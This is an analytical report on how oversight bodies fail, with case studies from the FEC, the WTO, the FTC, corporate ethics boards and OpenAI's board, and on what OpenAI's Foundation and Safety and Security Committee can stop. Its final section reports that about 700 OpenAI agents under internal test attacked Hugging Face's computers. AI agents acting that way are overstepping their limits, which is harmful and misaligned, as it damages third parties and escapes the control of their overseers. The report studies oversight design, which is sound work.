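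The stakes are the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. Miller and Vanberg's participants earned £10.30 on average for about an hour's work, and a bad decision cost them a few pounds. No ethical experiment can show how someone votes when she believes the wrong answer could kill people, or when a delay would reduce the value of her own shares by millions.

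## What happened when comparable boards were blocked, deserted or overruled?

Real boards have faced the high stakes that experiments lack. The best-documented cases are two US regulators, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and four boards that companies set up to check their own conduct. Most are well known because something went wrong, so they can show how boards fail but not how often.

### The Federal Election Commission

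The Federal Election Commission (FEC) is the civil regulator of campaign finance in the United States. Garrett (2025), in *Federal Election Commission*, sets out its rules. The president nominates six commissioners and the Senate confirms them. No more than three can belong to one party, and the two main parties have usually had three each. Commissioners serve a single six-year term, with two terms ending every second year, but can stay on until a successor arrives. Opening an investigation, approving a fine or writing a rule takes four yes votes, however many commissioners are in office.

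These decisions need four votes. With six commissioners in office, any three can block a decision, so either party can do so if its members vote together. Two can block when five are in office, and one can when four are. With only three, the commission cannot take any of these decisions. The rule keeps either party from using the commission against the other, which matters a great deal for a body that polices elections.

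In *Supplemental Responses*, the Republican commissioners Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor told Congress how often the commission had split with neither side reaching four votes. The figures cover enforcement cases that the commission discussed in closed session after April 2019 and had finished by May 2023. Another 168 cases needed no discussion because at least four commissioners agreed in a single vote.

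| | Cases | Share of the 451 cases discussed | Share of all 619 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one split vote | 289 | 64% | 47% |
| Every vote on the substance split | 64 | 14% | 10% |

Cooksey and colleagues, who had an interest in defending the commission, argue that the first row exaggerates the problem because commissioners often propose motions they expect to lose, to test support or put their view on record. Their point is still fair. In one case, commissioners rejected a motion to dismiss by 5–1 and then voted unanimously to pursue the violation, which ended in a substantial penalty. The second row is the better measure of deadlock, and it shows that about one case in ten closed without any decision on its substance. Split votes do seem to have become more common. In an earlier FEC count covering eight years, 269 of 839 closed cases (32%) had at least one split vote, compared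 with 47% here.

When the vote on a complaint is tied, the commission takes no action, so three commissioners can block enforcement without a fourth vote. According to Garrett, some campaign lawyers treat a tie as a chance to test the limits of the law because the commission has found no violation, while others think it leaves the legal question unresolved.

Empty seats have done more damage than ties. The commission has lost its quorum four times.

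| Period without a quorum | Length | Commissioners in office | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2008 | 6 months | 2 | The Senate confirmed new members |
| September 2019 to June 2020 | 9 months | 3 | The Senate confirmed one member |
| July to December 2020 | Almost 6 months | 3 | The Senate confirmed three members |
| Since May 2025 | 19 months by December 2026 | 3, then 2 | It has not ended |

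Between September 2019 and December 2026, the commission was without a quorum nearly 40% of the time.

The FEC's latest loss of a quorum followed three departures in just over three months. Sean Cooksey resigned in January 2025 to work for the vice president. President Trump then dismissed the Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub, who called the dismissal illegal. Allen Dickerson, a Republican, left when his term expired on 30 April, although he could have stayed until the Senate confirmed a successor. IVN's *FEC's Final Action Before Its Latest Shutdown Was Fining California Rep. Maxine Waters* (2025) reports that the commission had voted 4–0 the day before he left to fine a member of Congress $68,000. The fine needed all four votes, so the three commissioners remaining two days after the vote could not have imposed it.

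A third Republican, Trey Trainor, resigned in October 2025, leaving only two commissioners, both Democrats. The commission's internal rules let fewer than four commissioners approve routine matters, such as educational guides and some staff appointments, but not if all the yes votes come from one party. Garrett notes that this situation appears to have arisen for the first time. The rule, a safeguard against one-party control, may therefore stop the two remaining commissioners from approving even routine matters.

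CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reports that the Federal Election Commission (FEC) has not resolved a single enforcement case since it lost its quorum. In the year before the loss, it closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. Its backlog grew from 154 to 307 in one year. When two members of Congress asked for help in keeping AI chatbots from giving voters false information, a commissioner replied that the FEC "cannot proceed". The FEC (2026) also told a federal court that it lacked the authority to argue the merits of a lawsuit against it. The staff still collect and publish campaign finance reports, and the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes.

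Some of this lost work may never be made up. UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, which relays other outlets' reporting, says that 95 cases are approaching the five-year limit for seeking penalties in court. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer, told CBS News that campaigns are taking more risks because they think nobody will stop them. He is not neutral, since he now runs a group that files complaints with the commission, and he concedes that it rarely acted quickly even at full strength.

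Trump nominated two Republicans to the commission in February 2026, but by October the Senate had not held a hearing on either. Democratic senators objected in a letter (Senator Padilla's office, 2026) that he had not also nominated the Democrat their leader had proposed. The commission's chair asked for action on the two anyway. Broussard (2026), in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, wrote that six commissioners would be best, "but we'll take four." In December, Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that the commissioners still could not meet to examine possible violations. If the Senate confirms both nominees, the commission will have four members, two from each party, and every important decision will have to be unanimous.

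The president and senators choose the FEC's commissioners, and the FEC oversees their campaigns. One pending complaint is against the president, who denies wrongdoing. A company that appoints its own safety committee has the same conflict of interest. The comparison is weaker on timing, because the FEC mostly judges what campaigns have already done, while a safety committee can act before a release. If the committee's approval is required, a tie would block the release, whereas a tie at the FEC leaves a campaign unpunished.

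### The WTO's Appellate Body

The WTO's Appellate Body used to hear appeals in trade disputes between governments. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's trade ministry (METI), says the body is meant to have seven members, three of whom hear each case. The WTO's member governments appoint them by consensus, so a formal objection from any one of the 166 governments stops an appointment.

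The United States accused the WTO's Appellate Body of exceeding its mandate and blocked replacements for members whose terms ended from June 2017 onwards. Two more terms expired on 10 December 2019. That left one member, and an appeal needs three (*U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear New Appeals*, 2020). A working rule let departing members finish the appeals already assigned to them, but the Lowy Institute reported that one of the two refused. The United States had also complained about members serving after their terms ended. The last member's term ran out in late 2020.

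The harm arises because governments can still appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. If the losing side does so, the ruling never takes effect. Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void". Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) cites the head of the WTO's legal division, who counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States blocked a proposal from 130 countries to fill all seven seats, and also appealed to the empty body over a ruling on its own tax credits.

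The WTO uses almost the opposite rule for adopting rulings. Under "negative consensus", members adopt a ruling unless all of them agree to reject it, which the winning government is unlikely to do. One country therefore cannot veto a ruling, though it can veto the appointment of judges who would hear an appeal. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), from the US trade representative's office, mentions that negative consensus no longer applies once a party has appealed. With appointments vetoed, any government willing to appeal can therefore block a ruling.

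In September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of new members of the WTO's Appellate Body for the 100th time (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). In an April statement, it had said the WTO had still not addressed fundamental US concerns.

Officials disagree about how badly the WTO's dispute system is damaged. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the system has stopped functioning. Governments still bring disputes, panels still rule on them, and some members, including China, Brazil and the EU, have used a substitute arrangement for appeals since 2020. But in *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), the European Union says the WTO no longer guarantees a binding and independent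 resolution. Both can be right, because the system works only if the losing government accepts the ruling, and many governments choose not to appeal.

The United States resembles the permanent member who rejects every candidate in the earlier model of forced replacement. A company could reproduce the problem by requiring every trustee or director to approve each new member of its oversight body. It could probably fix the rule more easily than 166 governments can, provided the fix didn't require the consent of those who hold the veto. A company could also reproduce the incentive to leave seats empty. If it could appeal against its safety committee's decision to hold a model, and release the model while the appeal was pending, management would have a strong incentive to keep the appeals panel short of members.

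### Trump v. Slaughter and the power to dismiss

In the first two cases, most of the trouble arose because members left and appointers did not replace them. *Trump v. Slaughter* was about dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which works on antitrust and consumer protection, has five seats, and no party can hold more than three. By statute, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court had upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

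In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democrats on the commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving any such cause, the ABA Journal reports. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* quotes the dismissal letters, which described their service as "inconsistent with my administration's priorities." Slaughter sued, and two lower courts sided with her.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the reasoning. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it for him. An agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by writing binding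 rules, judging cases or suing in federal court. The three dissenters answered that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that independent agencies had existed since 1887.

The decision directly covers only the FTC. But dozens of other commissions have similar protections, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can probably now fire their members at will. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is an exception, at least for now. In a separate case on the same day, the Court let Fed governor Lisa Cook keep her seat. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow, decided on the ground that she had not had a chance to argue her case. Texas Standard reports that the vote was 5–4 and that Cook's lawsuit continues.

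The Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems, has four seats, and no party may hold more than two. Less than two weeks after the *Slaughter* ruling, Trump dismissed its two Democrats and its one remaining Republican resigned, which left the commission with no members. NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026) quotes an official who cited *Slaughter* as the authority for the dismissals.

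The FTC kept working after the dismissals because its own rules set the quorum at a majority of the commissioners in office. The remaining Republicans could carry on and no longer had to hear dissent. The FEC always needs four votes to act, and no party can hold more than three seats, so the president can help to paralyse it by dismissing members but cannot give his party control. A fixed vote requirement limits what someone who wants the body to act can gain by removing opponents, but it does not protect against someone who wants the body to do nothing.

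The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond with quorum or supermajority rules for other agencies, but warns that these might keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all. The Federal Election Commission already has this problem.

The job security of Anthropic's trustees, and of directors at any other private company, depends on company law and the company's founding documents, not on *Slaughter*. The case does matter for public oversight of AI. If Congress set up a commission that could order a company to withdraw a model, the commission would be enforcing a law against private parties, so the president could probably dismiss its members at will, and an AI company that failed to persuade them might turn to the president instead.

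### Two advisory boards that could not stop anything

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. It chose eight outsiders to advise the company on difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition. The council was to meet four times that year and had no power over products.

One member of Google's council withdrew within days. More than 2,000 employees then signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April rather than defend or replace her. It had announced the council nine days earlier, and the members had not yet met. Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

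Google's council closed before it could deadlock. It was brought down by people who were neither members nor appointers, and no voting rule would have saved it. Google had also given it no protection against closure, such as fixed terms, its own money or a decision that the company had to wait for. Closing it removed an embarrassment and didn't delay any product.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 to review products before the company sold them. Its members were outside experts in policing, technology and civil liberties. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed.

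In 2022 a majority of Axon's AI ethics board voted against a small trial of Taser-equipped drones with police forces. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned within days. Axon paused the project as the resignations became public and later set up a new advisory group.

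The resignations may have led Axon to pause the drone plan, which the board's vote had not done. It is hard to say how much they contributed, since the plan had also attracted heavy criticism from other people. When most members of an advisory board resign publicly, they damage the company's reputation, so the threat of resigning gives them a sort of veto. But they can use it only once, and they then lose their access to later decisions. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with facial recognition. The members who resigned might not have prevented that test if they had stayed, but by then they could only criticise it from outside.

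These two boards are close comparisons for AI developers because a technology company picked the members and asked them about its own products. The comparison is poor, however, for a committee with formal power over releases. If its members resigned in protest, they could leave it without a quorum, and the company might then be free to release the model they were worried about.

### Ben & Jerry's and a parent company that went round its board

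When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent, self-perpetuating board that could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Unilever could not easily remove the directors.

The arrangement lasted about two decades without a public crisis. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their pension funds' Unilever investments. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth in six months. Investors were also unhappy in January 2022 about Unilever's attempt to buy the drugmaker GSK's consumer-health business, which probably explains part of the fall.

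In 2022 Unilever bypassed the Ben & Jerry's board by giving the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. The board sued, and the two sides settled later that year. Further disputes followed, including one over Unilever's removal of the brand's chief executive, and the co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit in 2025. Unilever then spun off its ice-cream business as a separate company, Magnum. In December 2025 Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on board service, which made the chair and two other members ineligible. The members' right to choose their successors did not protect them from this rule.

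Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", the risk that people appointed to guard a company's mission hurt investors and end up with the opposite of what they wanted. The licence is evidence for this, since the board tried to end sales by one licensee and that licensee now has the right to sell permanently. Fried blames a board that could do what it liked and was too hard to remove. But one could as easily conclude that the board had too little power, because Unilever could still sell the disputed rights. If that sale had required the board's consent, the licence would have ended, though Unilever's investors might have lost even more.

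Gioino reports that only three companies have ever let such guardians override investors, and the other two are OpenAI and Anthropic. That definition leaves out many less publicized examples, such as the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the Danish brewer since the 1880s, and the foundation that controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Those foundations hold most of the shareholder votes, so they are in a much stronger position than directors inside a subsidiary, but they show that a body with a mission can control a profitable company for a long time.

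For an AI developer, the most useful part of the story is how Unilever got around the board's decision. If a safety board refused to release a model, the parent company might license the weights to another firm or move the research team to a different subsidiary. The board's decision would still be in force but would no longer control what happened to the model. The analogy is weaker on expertise, because the directors of Ben & Jerry's took a position on a political conflict, which Unilever could claim to judge as well as they did. A safety board would normally have test results to support its decision.

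### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts and accounts, is the only company-created board in this section that has neither collapsed nor lost a major public dispute with its parent company. Meta published the board's charter in 2019. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. Meta pays for the board through a separate trust. It put in $130 million at the start and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they decide cases.

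A panel of five normally hears each case. If its members cannot all agree, the majority decides, so a tie is impossible when all five vote. Only a majority of the whole board can reject the panel's draft and send the case to a new panel.

Meta has to carry out the Oversight Board's decision on a post unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to the board's broader recommendations. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), by two board members, reports that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That figure is hard to interpret because the board calculated it and counted partial adoption as success, and because a board that wants to be heard may avoid recommending things that Meta would refuse.

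The board has less influence when Meta changes its policies without consulting it. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and not saying whether it had studied their effects on human rights. The board's formal powers had not changed, but it could rule only on individual posts, and Meta could rewrite the rules for billions of them.

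Yoshino and Lemos recommend a similar body for AI companies, with protected funding and fixed terms. They are promoting their own institution, though they admit that it is "far from perfect" and that moderating content is different from governing AI. Meta can reverse a mistaken decision about a post, but an AI company can't recall published weights. Leaving up one post also costs Meta almost nothing, whereas a binding decision to hold back a major model could cost an AI company billions. Meta's good record of following binding decisions is therefore weak evidence of how an AI company would behave.

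### How the routes to failure compare

| Route | Case | Who could start it | What the remaining members could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | FEC, 2019 to 2023 | Any three of six members | Decide other cases |
| Empty seats | FEC since 2025; WTO | Members who left, or anyone able to block replacements | Little or nothing |
| Mass resignation | Axon | The members themselves | Give advice that carried less weight |
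| Dismissal | FTC | The president | Carry on as before |
| Dissolution | Google | The company | Nothing, since no board was left |
| Override or neglect | Ben & Jerry's; Meta | The parent company | Sue, or criticise in public |

Ties did the least damage because a tied vote stops only one decision, and the same six FEC commissioners can still agree on the next case. A missing quorum stops all decisions for as long as the appointers allow, which has been 19 months so far at the FEC and seven years at the WTO. Disabling a board this way also takes less effort than the other routes, because nobody has to defend a dismissal or overrule a decision in public. The Senate could keep the FEC without a quorum just by not scheduling a hearing.

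These routes can also combine, as they did when the FEC lost its quorum in 2025. One member left for another job, the president dismissed a second, a third chose not to stay beyond his term, and the Senate confirmed no replacements. If any one of the three had stayed, the commission would have kept its quorum at least until Trainor left in October. So a board that can survive one departure may still be fragile if several members have reasons to leave in the same year.

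The FEC's counts are the only figures here that include successes as well as failures. The commissioners settled at least one substantive question in about nine of every ten cases closed between 2019 and 2023, despite a rule that seems designed for deadlock. No such list exists for company boards. Journalists wrote about Google's council because it collapsed in nine days, and they pay less attention to a committee that meets every month and sometimes persuades management to change its plans. Some failures also go unreported, because a safety committee that approves everything, or hears about a model only after its release, may never have a tied vote or a resignation.

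Empty seats and neglect are probably a greater risk to a safety committee at an AI company than tied votes. The company's board usually fills the seats and can change the committee's rules, and management decides how early the committee sees a model. The president and the Senate have similar control over who sits on the FEC, but they have to use it in public, while a company can leave a seat empty for a year without telling anyone outside.

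## Why did OpenAI's board break up in 2023, and what has replaced it?

OpenAI's board left seats vacant for much of 2023. In November, four of the six remaining directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later, he had his job back and three of the four were leaving the board.

In 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit company, and the nonprofit's directors governed both. They chose their own successors, and investors could not remove them. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity.

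### Six directors and the unfilled seats

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) lists the six directors. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three more directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier in the year.

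Appointing a director took four of the board's six votes, so any three directors could block an appointment. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thought the two sides were blocking each other deliberately. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2023), Gwern argued that removing Toner would have given Altman "a temporary majority". Altman could then have chosen her replacement and, with that person's vote, every later director. Gwern argued that the other directors understood this too, and that this was why the board had been unable to agree on new members.

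The table sets out the argument, assuming that appointments needed a majority of the directors in office and that Sutskever would have sided with Altman and Brockman.

| | Votes necessary | Altman's side | The others | Who can fill a seat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six directors | 4 | 3 | 3 | Neither side |
| Toner leaves | 3 | 3 | 2 | Altman's side |
| An ally takes her seat | 4 | 4 | 2 | Altman's side |

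Removing Toner also took four votes under the same rule, so Altman's side needed D'Angelo or McCauley to agree, or Toner to resign. Toner had co-written a paper in October 2023 suggesting that ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to rush out their own products. Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing* reports that Altman said the paper had harmed the company and then sought support for removing her. According to The Decoder, he allegedly met directors one at a time and played their statements off against each other. Toner later accused him of lying to other directors to get her off the board, as Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* recounts.

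Gwern was not on the board and was guessing at the directors' motives. The argument also depends on Sutskever, who voted against Altman within weeks. Boards can also leave seats empty for more ordinary reasons, such as candidates declining. But the arithmetic holds on any evenly divided board that picks its own members. It doesn't require a member with a personal veto, unlike the model of forced replacement in which one permanent member rejects every candidate.

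### Five days in November

Sutskever spent part of that autumn building a case against Altman. According to Znews' *Sự thật về cha đẻ ChatGPT*, a Vietnamese summary of a New Yorker investigation, he compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and personnel documents. He photographed them with a phone so the company would not notice, and sent three other directors self-deleting memos. One memo began with a list that accused Altman of lying.

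Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner then voted to dismiss Altman. They were four of the six directors, exactly the number needed. People usually describe the vote as 4–2, but that is not quite accurate because Brockman did not take part in the meeting.

| Date in November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 | The board dismisses Altman, makes Mira Murati interim chief executive and removes Brockman as chair. Brockman quits as president |
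| 18 | Under pressure from investors and staff, the board reportedly wants both men back |
| 19 | Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, replaces Murati as interim chief |
| 20 | Microsoft announces that it will hire Altman and Brockman. Nearly 670 of 700 employees threaten to follow them |
| 22 | Altman and Brockman return, and OpenAI has a new board |

The employees made their threat in an open letter. They wanted the directors to appoint two new independent directors and then resign, and suggested Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Hurd, who had left the board that summer. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Znews reports that the investor Josh Kushner suspended a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and said he would complete it only if Altman returned.

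Sutskever signed the employees' letter, but the other three board members could still outvote him. The board had been down to four members since Altman and Brockman left it on 17 November, so reversing the dismissal would have taken Sutskever's vote and two others. In this war of attrition, the board lost more by waiting than Altman did, because each day brought it closer to governing a company with no staff, while he already had another job.

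Taylor chaired the new board, whose other members were D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman and Brockman did not get seats, although Altman rejoined the board later. Znews reports that Altman chose Taylor and Summers after private conversations with them. If so, he had considerable influence over the board that would supervise him, but not complete control, since D'Angelo had just voted to dismiss him.

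### Why did the dismissal fail?

One explanation is that the four directors handled Altman's firing badly. They told the public that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no example. They had not warned Microsoft, OpenAI's most important partner. Sutskever had taken the precaution of setting his memo about Altman to delete itself, which made things worse because the directors could then make little use of it to persuade 700 angry employees.

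The four could not lose a single vote, and they may have kept their plan secret for fear that Altman would win one of them over. Sutskever did change sides within three days. It might have been safer to use their majority first to fill the three empty seats with people they trusted. They would then have had seven votes out of nine, and still six after Sutskever changed sides. But they would have had to agree on three names, and Altman would have realized what they were planning.

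The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the old board acted within its discretion but hastily and without a full inquiry, and Altman's conduct did not require his removal. This is a mild version of the poor-process explanation. The review is hard to rely on because WilmerHale produced no written report. According to Znews, people involved told the New Yorker that the firm had looked only for clear evidence of crimes, and one said that it had not found Altman to be a man of perfect integrity.

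On another view, better manners would not have saved the board, because it had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but no power to stop employees from leaving or Microsoft from hiring them. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who coined the phrase "Ben & Jerry's risk", told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". Altman is still at OpenAI, while the directors who worried most about safety have gone, along with several leading safety researchers. But the directors may also have failed because they had almost no options between asking Altman questions and dismissing him.

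It is unclear whether a fuller explanation would have kept the staff. Fan and Nguyen report that the signatories rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe, so an appeal to safety would probably have failed. Proof that Altman had misled the board might have worked better, especially with employees who had no strong feelings about him.

Toner defends the dismissal as an attempt to carry out the board's duty of oversight. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF News, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said the directors had concluded that they could no longer trust Altman and were not getting the information they needed to do their job. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Gioino reports that former directors also testified in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that Altman had misled them. The jury ruled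 against Musk, but it did not decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

Some support comes from outside the testimony. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes the New Yorker's account of a call after the dismissal, in which the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception. He reportedly replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman doesn't recall saying this but doesn't deny it.

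Most of this testimony comes from people who voted against Altman and have a reason to defend their decision. Still, several of them agree, and Sutskever collected his documents before the dispute became public. The directors probably had good grounds to doubt what they were hearing, which makes their attempt at oversight reasonable but doesn't excuse their failure to plan for what would happen next. Secrecy also further weakened a board that was already weak in practice.

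### What can the OpenAI Foundation do now?

In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for promises from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains the promises made to California, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) contains those made to Delaware.

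The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it can replace them at any time. The Foundation has this control despite owning a minority of the company. When the reorganisation closed, it held about 26% of the ordinary equity, Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

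The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, create other shares that can vote on directors. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any loss of its sole right to appoint directors. But the Foundation can give up its Class N shares, and it would then lose most of these powers.

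Neither attorney general's document specifies how many of the Foundation's directors must agree before it appoints or removes a company director. Both describe the power to appoint as "sole" but don't use that word for the power to remove. This may be loose drafting, or it may mean that other shareholders can remove directors too. The company's certificate of incorporation should settle the point.

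### Two boards with mostly the same members

OpenAI's account of its structure lists eight Foundation directors: Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sit on the company's board. In July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who head the financial companies Nubank and BNY, joined both boards. In September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board. The table assumes that nobody has left and that both boards decide by simple majority.

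| | Foundation board | Company board |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | 11 | 9 |
| Directors who sit on both | 9 | 9 |
| Votes necessary if everyone attends | 6 | 5 |
| Kolter and Christiano | 2 votes | Observers without a vote |

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the reorganisation, told Obsolete in *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that having near-identical boards undermines the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors. At the time, Kolter was the only difference between the two boards, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been deciding whether to remove themselves.

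With Christiano on the Foundation's board, a minority of the company's board could replace the majority if he and Kolter supported it. When the Foundation had ten directors, a majority was six, so Kolter needed five directors who sat on both boards. Those five were already a majority of the company's board and could have got their way there without removing anyone. With eleven directors a majority is still six, but Kolter and Christiano now need only four of the others. If the company's board voted 5–4 to go ahead with something risky, the four who lost could join Kolter and Christiano on the Foundation's board, win there by 6–5 and replace the five who outvoted them.

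This is a form of forced replacement, since fewer than half of the company's directors could start it and carry it through with outside help. There is no sign that anyone has tried or intended it, and four directors who had just lost a vote would have to be willing to repeat something like 2023. It would no longer be possible if the Foundation required a larger majority for removals. Adding one more director to both boards would have the same effect, because the four losers of a 6–4 vote would then have only six of the Foundation's twelve votes, even with Kolter and Christiano on their side.

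The attorneys general wanted some separation between the Foundation's board and the company's. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year, and Christiano seems to meet that condition. California's version specifies at least one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter. If "current" means already on the Foundation's board in October 2025, Christiano would not count, and another director would have to leave the company's board.

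Critics doubt that the Foundation is independent enough to use its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that considers the reorganisation a loss for the public, points out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, and that California lets the company's board judge whether its own directors are independent. In October 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted another critic, Weissman, who called the Foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit board's dismissal of the chief executive in 2023 is evidence against that claim, although the outcome somewhat supports him.

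The promises may not be permanent. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares on the stock market in 2027 or sooner. Fried told Gioino that if the company's structure put investors off, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

### What can the Safety and Security Committee stop?

The Foundation's strongest power over any single decision comes through its Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. Under both agreements, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who must balance the two.

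The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. Kolter was describing his own committee, however. He also did not identify the models, so it's unclear whether these were long delays to important products or a few days' wait for a missing test.

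OpenAI has not published the contract that determines what happens if the committee's vote is tied. In its memorandum with California, OpenAI promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under which a tied vote would stop a release. But the memorandum also describes an authority to halt releases, under which a tied vote would allow the release to proceed. Сизов (2026) states in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, that the committee has the final say on releases. That fits an approval right better, but a journalist's summary isn't enough to establish the contract's terms.

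Ties are now less likely. The committee began with four members in 2024, and Christiano makes five if they all remain. Neither agreement specifies the committee's quorum or how many votes it needs, and neither fixes its membership. The memorandum requires the Foundation to notify California before any material change to the committee's authority, but a majority that wanted a more relaxed committee could replace its members without changing its authority.

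Christiano is a surprising choice for a board that wants to avoid conflict. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop a standard method of training language models on human feedback, and has since advised the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI could cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Toner's milder criticism in 2023 had led to a campaign to remove her. OpenAI appointed Christiano anyway, which suggests that the board has become more tolerant of dissent, or at least that it needed his reputation after a bad summer.

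### A release veto and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, which the company was testing internally, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop them. The company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. Because the incident did not involve a release, a committee that votes only on releases would have had no decision to make.

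The committee may have the power to stop more than releases. It oversees safety practices in both the development and release of models, and its approval right could extend to a training run or a risky test. But a halt to releases is the only stop explicitly mentioned in either agreement.

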